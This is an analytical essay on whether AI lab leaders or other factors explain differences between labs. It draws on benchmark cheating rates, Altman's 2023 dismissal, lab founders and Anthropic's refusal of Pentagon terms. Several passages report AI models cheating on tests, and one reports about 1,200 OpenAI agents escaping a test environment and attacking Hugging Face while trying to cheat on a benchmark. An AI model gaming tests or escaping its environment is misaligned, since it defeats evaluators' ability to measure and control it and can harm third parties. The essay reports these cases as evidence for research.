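Gray Swan's cheating test covers 20 models, including more than one from some labs. Five of the scores are those of GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8 percent), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1), Google's Gemini 4 Neon (8.0), Grok 4.7 (50.9) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8). Their mean is 25.3 percent, and the squared distances from it total 3,411. Google's two models are each 27.4 points from their own average of 35.4 percent, so variation within Google makes up 2 × 27.4², or about 1,502, of that total. The other labs have one model each and so add no variation within labs. Lab identity therefore accounts for 1 − 1,502 ÷ 3,411, or 56 percent, of the variance in these five scores.

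That 56 percent is less than random numbers would give on average. Four labs add three parameters, and five models can vary in only four independent ways, so noise would average 3 ÷ 4, or 75 percent. Adjusted R-squared, which corrects for this, is 1 − 0.44 × 4 ÷ 1 = −0.76. There are ten ways to choose which two of the five models share a maker, and seven of the nine wrong choices would make lab identity explain more than the correct one does.

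Gray Swan and Faisal give individual rates for ten of the 20 models.

| Lab | Leader | Cheating rates of its models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman | 0.8%, 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Amodei | 4.1%, 4.1%, 14.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis | 8.0%, 18.6%, 19.5%, 62.8% |
| SpaceX | Musk | 50.9% |

The result depends heavily on which models the researcher includes.

| Models compared | Share that goes with the lab | Average share from random numbers | Adjusted R-squared |
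|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 56% | 75% | −0.76 |
| All ten | 56% | 33% | 0.34 |
| All except Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 38% | 0.88 |
| All except Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 | 63% | 29% | 0.49 |

Leaving out one Google model raises the share from 56 to 93 percent, and leaving out Grok as well lowers it to 63 percent. The ten models also include the highest and lowest rates in the tracker, so they are not a random selection.

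The order of the models is better evidence that the lab matters. Faisal reports that the seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If those two companies had built half of the 20 models and the order were random, this would happen about one time in 650. So the lab probably does matter, perhaps through its training methods, its data or its attention to cheating.

The differences between labs may not come from their leaders, because rates also vary widely under the same leader. Google's rates range over 54.8 points under Hassabis, more than the 50.1 points between Altman's best model and Musk's. The Flash models are Google's smaller, faster line, and version 3.8 is older than the Gemini 4 models, so size and date may explain much of that range. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5 under the same chief executive.

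The ranking of labs also changes from test to test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute counted how often models broke the rules in its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI did worse than Anthropic in July but better in December, on a different test and with newer models. Google's newest models are only average on cheating but were among the best at resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in the material they read.

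An accident may explain some of OpenAI's low cheating rate. In July about 1,200 of its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Any chief executive would have been under pressure to reduce cheating after that. Altman may have responded more forcefully than another leader would have, but we can't tell from the cheating rates whether he did.

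### OpenAI's five days without Sam Altman

Only one of these labs has removed its leader. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over for two days. The board then appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who had said publicly that AI development should slow down a great deal. The directors reportedly also asked Amodei to take the job and merge Anthropic with OpenAI, but he declined.

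Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board reinstated him and resigned. They included Murati and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him. By the night of 21 November the company had agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

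Many people regard this as proof of Altman's personal power. He had recruited much of the staff and raised the money that paid them. Few employees would threaten to resign for a chief executive they barely knew. Bolinger and colleagues found that executives gain influence through the people they hire, and the people Altman had hired saved his job.

Staff and investors also had strong financial reasons to want him back. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal might have collapsed without him. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company and held a licence to its technology, so its offer to employ the whole staff was credible. Perhaps staff and investors would have defended any chief executive who had made them so much money.

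Both explanations predict that nearly everyone would sign, so the number of signatures doesn't help us choose between them. It would help to know whether employees with few shares signed as readily as those with many, and whether people signed because they wanted Altman back or because their colleagues had signed. Private messages from that weekend would be better evidence than what the signatories have said since.

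Even if personal loyalty explains all the signatures, OpenAI might have acted the same way under someone else. A leader can be very hard to remove because he does what the staff and investors already want. Testing upper echelons theory would require comparing OpenAI under Altman with OpenAI under someone with other beliefs, such as Shear. But Shear spent his few days in charge negotiating, helped to arrange Altman's return, and never had time to set a policy on research or safety.

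The dismissal may not have been about such policies either. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust caused it, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. If so, the staff weren't choosing between a fast and a cautious strategy. We can learn little from the episode about how much Altman's beliefs affect what OpenAI builds, though it is good evidence that the board had less control than its legal powers implied.

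### Labs founded by people who left other labs

Founders have made choices that no later chief executive could make. Musk, Altman and others set up OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to control advanced AI. Several people then left OpenAI and founded labs of their own:

- Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements over how to develop AI safely.
- Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023.
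- Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence.
- Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

Variance decomposition tends to attribute founders' lasting choices to the firm. For example, if Anthropic has a second chief executive, the usual procedure will count the trust that elects most of its directors as a feature of the firm, even though particular people created the trust because of their beliefs.

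The new labs also differed from one another from the start. Safe Superintelligence gave up revenue to focus on research, while xAI released a chatbot within months. Yet their founders had worked at or helped to run the same company, and the labs recruited from much the same group of researchers. The field alone does not easily explain why they began so differently.

But people leave successful firms to start new ones in most fast-growing industries, whatever they believe. Investors were eager to fund anyone with a record in AI, and a founder usually owns far more of the new company than of the old one. A new lab also has to distinguish itself from OpenAI and Google. In 2021 no large commercial lab had made caution its main selling point, so a founder with no strong views on safety might also have chosen it.

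Knowing what the founders argued for before they left would help to separate these explanations. Suppose a group at OpenAI had proposed a binding rule on dangerous models, lost the argument and adopted the same rule at the new company. The founders' beliefs would then be the likelier source of the rule, since the group had wanted it before it needed to attract customers. If the idea first appeared in a presentation to investors, it would more plausibly have come from the search for a gap in the market.

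Another test is whether the difference lasts once it puts the lab at a disadvantage. Anthropic's record on this test is mixed. It published its framework when no law or rival required one, but in 2026 it gave up its unconditional promise to pause. Some of the founders' original beliefs may have weakened, or the founders may have kept those beliefs and decided that the promise no longer served them. A policy change under the same leader is hard to interpret without knowing what the leader thought before and after.

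Founders can also affect rival labs in ways that comparisons between labs miss. Suppose Anthropic's founding leads every other lab to spend an extra 2 percent of its budget on safety, but also to release each model two months earlier because it has another competitor to beat. The gaps between the labs would stay the same, so a study of those gaps would not detect the founders' effect on the whole field.

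### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The best comparison so far comes from similar demands the US Defense Department made of several labs. In 2025 the department, which the government now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In January 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.

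Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

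The other three companies reached agreements. xAI accepted the lawful-use standard shortly before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced a deal on the night of 27 February. Altman said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. After critics called the terms too loose, OpenAI added clearer wording on surveillance. Google accepted similar terms in the spring.

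Coercive pressure can explain why three labs agreed, but it can't by itself explain why the fourth refused. Amodei's beliefs are an obvious possible explanation. He had long argued that some military uses of AI would threaten democracy even if they were legal. A chief executive who thought existing law was enough protection could have read the same contract and seen no reason to object. Hambrick and Mason described this kind of difference in interpretation.

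Anthropic's position in the market might also have led it to refuse. Its annualized revenue was about $14 billion in February 2026, so the whole contract was worth at most 1.4 percent of a year's sales. Many of its researchers and some of its customers had chosen it for its caution, and disappointing them might have hurt it more than disappointing the Pentagon.

That explanation is less convincing for what Anthropic did next. Officials had threatened the supply chain label before Anthropic refused, and the label could cost Anthropic far more than losing the contract because it also affects which products military contractors use. Anthropic still kept its restrictions and went to court. A company that cared only about its image could have accepted something like OpenAI's compromise and presented it as a success.

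Still, four companies and one refusal are a very small sample. Anything that only Anthropic had, including its chief executive, its trust and its customers, would explain the refusal equally well. The four companies also faced somewhat different pressures. Claude was already in use on the department's classified networks, so Anthropic had business to lose by refusing, while OpenAI could win business by agreeing. Google decided after seeing what happened to a company that refused.

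Comparing each leader with his own past shows the field's influence more clearly. Hassabis reportedly made it a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014 that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. In 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-signed the explanation. Altman was in charge of OpenAI both when it had a general ban on military uses and when it removed that ban from its policies in 2024. Anthropic loosened its terms under Amodei. All three labs moved in the same direction without changing leaders, which suggests that government demand, competition or the international situation shifted what the whole field would accept. The leaders may explain how far each lab went.

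It is also unclear whether the decision to refuse was Amodei's or a wider group's. Seven co-founders share voting control of Anthropic, and most of them left OpenAI with him. If they all wanted to refuse, replacing him with any of the others would have made no difference, and a study of chief executives would credit him with the founding team's decision. Minutes of Anthropic's discussions between 24 and 26 February could settle this, since they should record who proposed refusing, who objected and whether anybody changed their mind.

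The courts may provide another test. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's decision two to one, holding that it had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the head of the department "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Anthropic also complains that the department skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises a broader argument that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

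If the ruling stands, leaders who dislike the Pentagon's terms will have less freedom to refuse them, so their acceptance will be weaker evidence of what they believe. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that sided with the executive. Suppose it reverses this one too and the threat of punishment disappears. If the other labs then ask for restrictions like Anthropic's, fear of the government probably stopped them from asking before. If they keep their existing terms, their leaders' views or their wish for military business would explain their choice better than fear.

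### Founders, staff and investors who choose one another

In all these cases, the leader's beliefs are hard to separate from those of the people around him, because people choose which lab to join. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, of whom 30 want strict limits on military work. Fifteen of the 30 leave to found a new lab with five colleagues who don't want strict limits. Strict limits then have the support of 15 of 20 researchers (75 percent) at the new lab and 15 of 80 (19 percent) at the old one, though nobody has changed their mind. If the new lab refuses a military contract and the old one accepts, the leaders may have acted on their own beliefs, or each may have done what most of the staff wanted.

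Investors also choose which labs to fund. Someone who wants quick profits has little reason to fund a lab that promises to sell nothing for years, so its founder will mostly face investors who already agree with the plan. A founder may therefore seem to have a lot of discretion because the people who would have objected invested elsewhere.

More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this. If each lab's staff is exactly as cautious as its leader, a theory in which only the leader matters and one in which only the staff matter make the same predictions for every lab. To distinguish the two theories, we need cases in which leaders and staff disagree.

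Employees seem to have more influence over a lab's decisions when a large share of them act together, though three cases can't establish a rule. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees, roughly 5 percent of the workforce, signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. At OpenAI in 2023 more than 90 percent of employees opposed the board, and they won within days. In 2026 several hundred Google employees, well under 1 percent, urged the company to refuse classified military work, and it went ahead. Google may also have dropped Maven because the contract was small, and rejected the 2026 appeal because its rivals had already signed.

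Researchers could learn more from the next change of leader at a large lab, especially if the old leader leaves for reasons unrelated to strategy. The successor would inherit a staff that the predecessor had attracted. If the lab changed course within a few months, before many employees had left or joined, the new leader would be the most likely cause. If it changed only as the staff turned over, the people the new leader attracted would probably matter more than the leader's own decisions. Researchers would need to have recorded the lab's policies and its employees' views before the succession.
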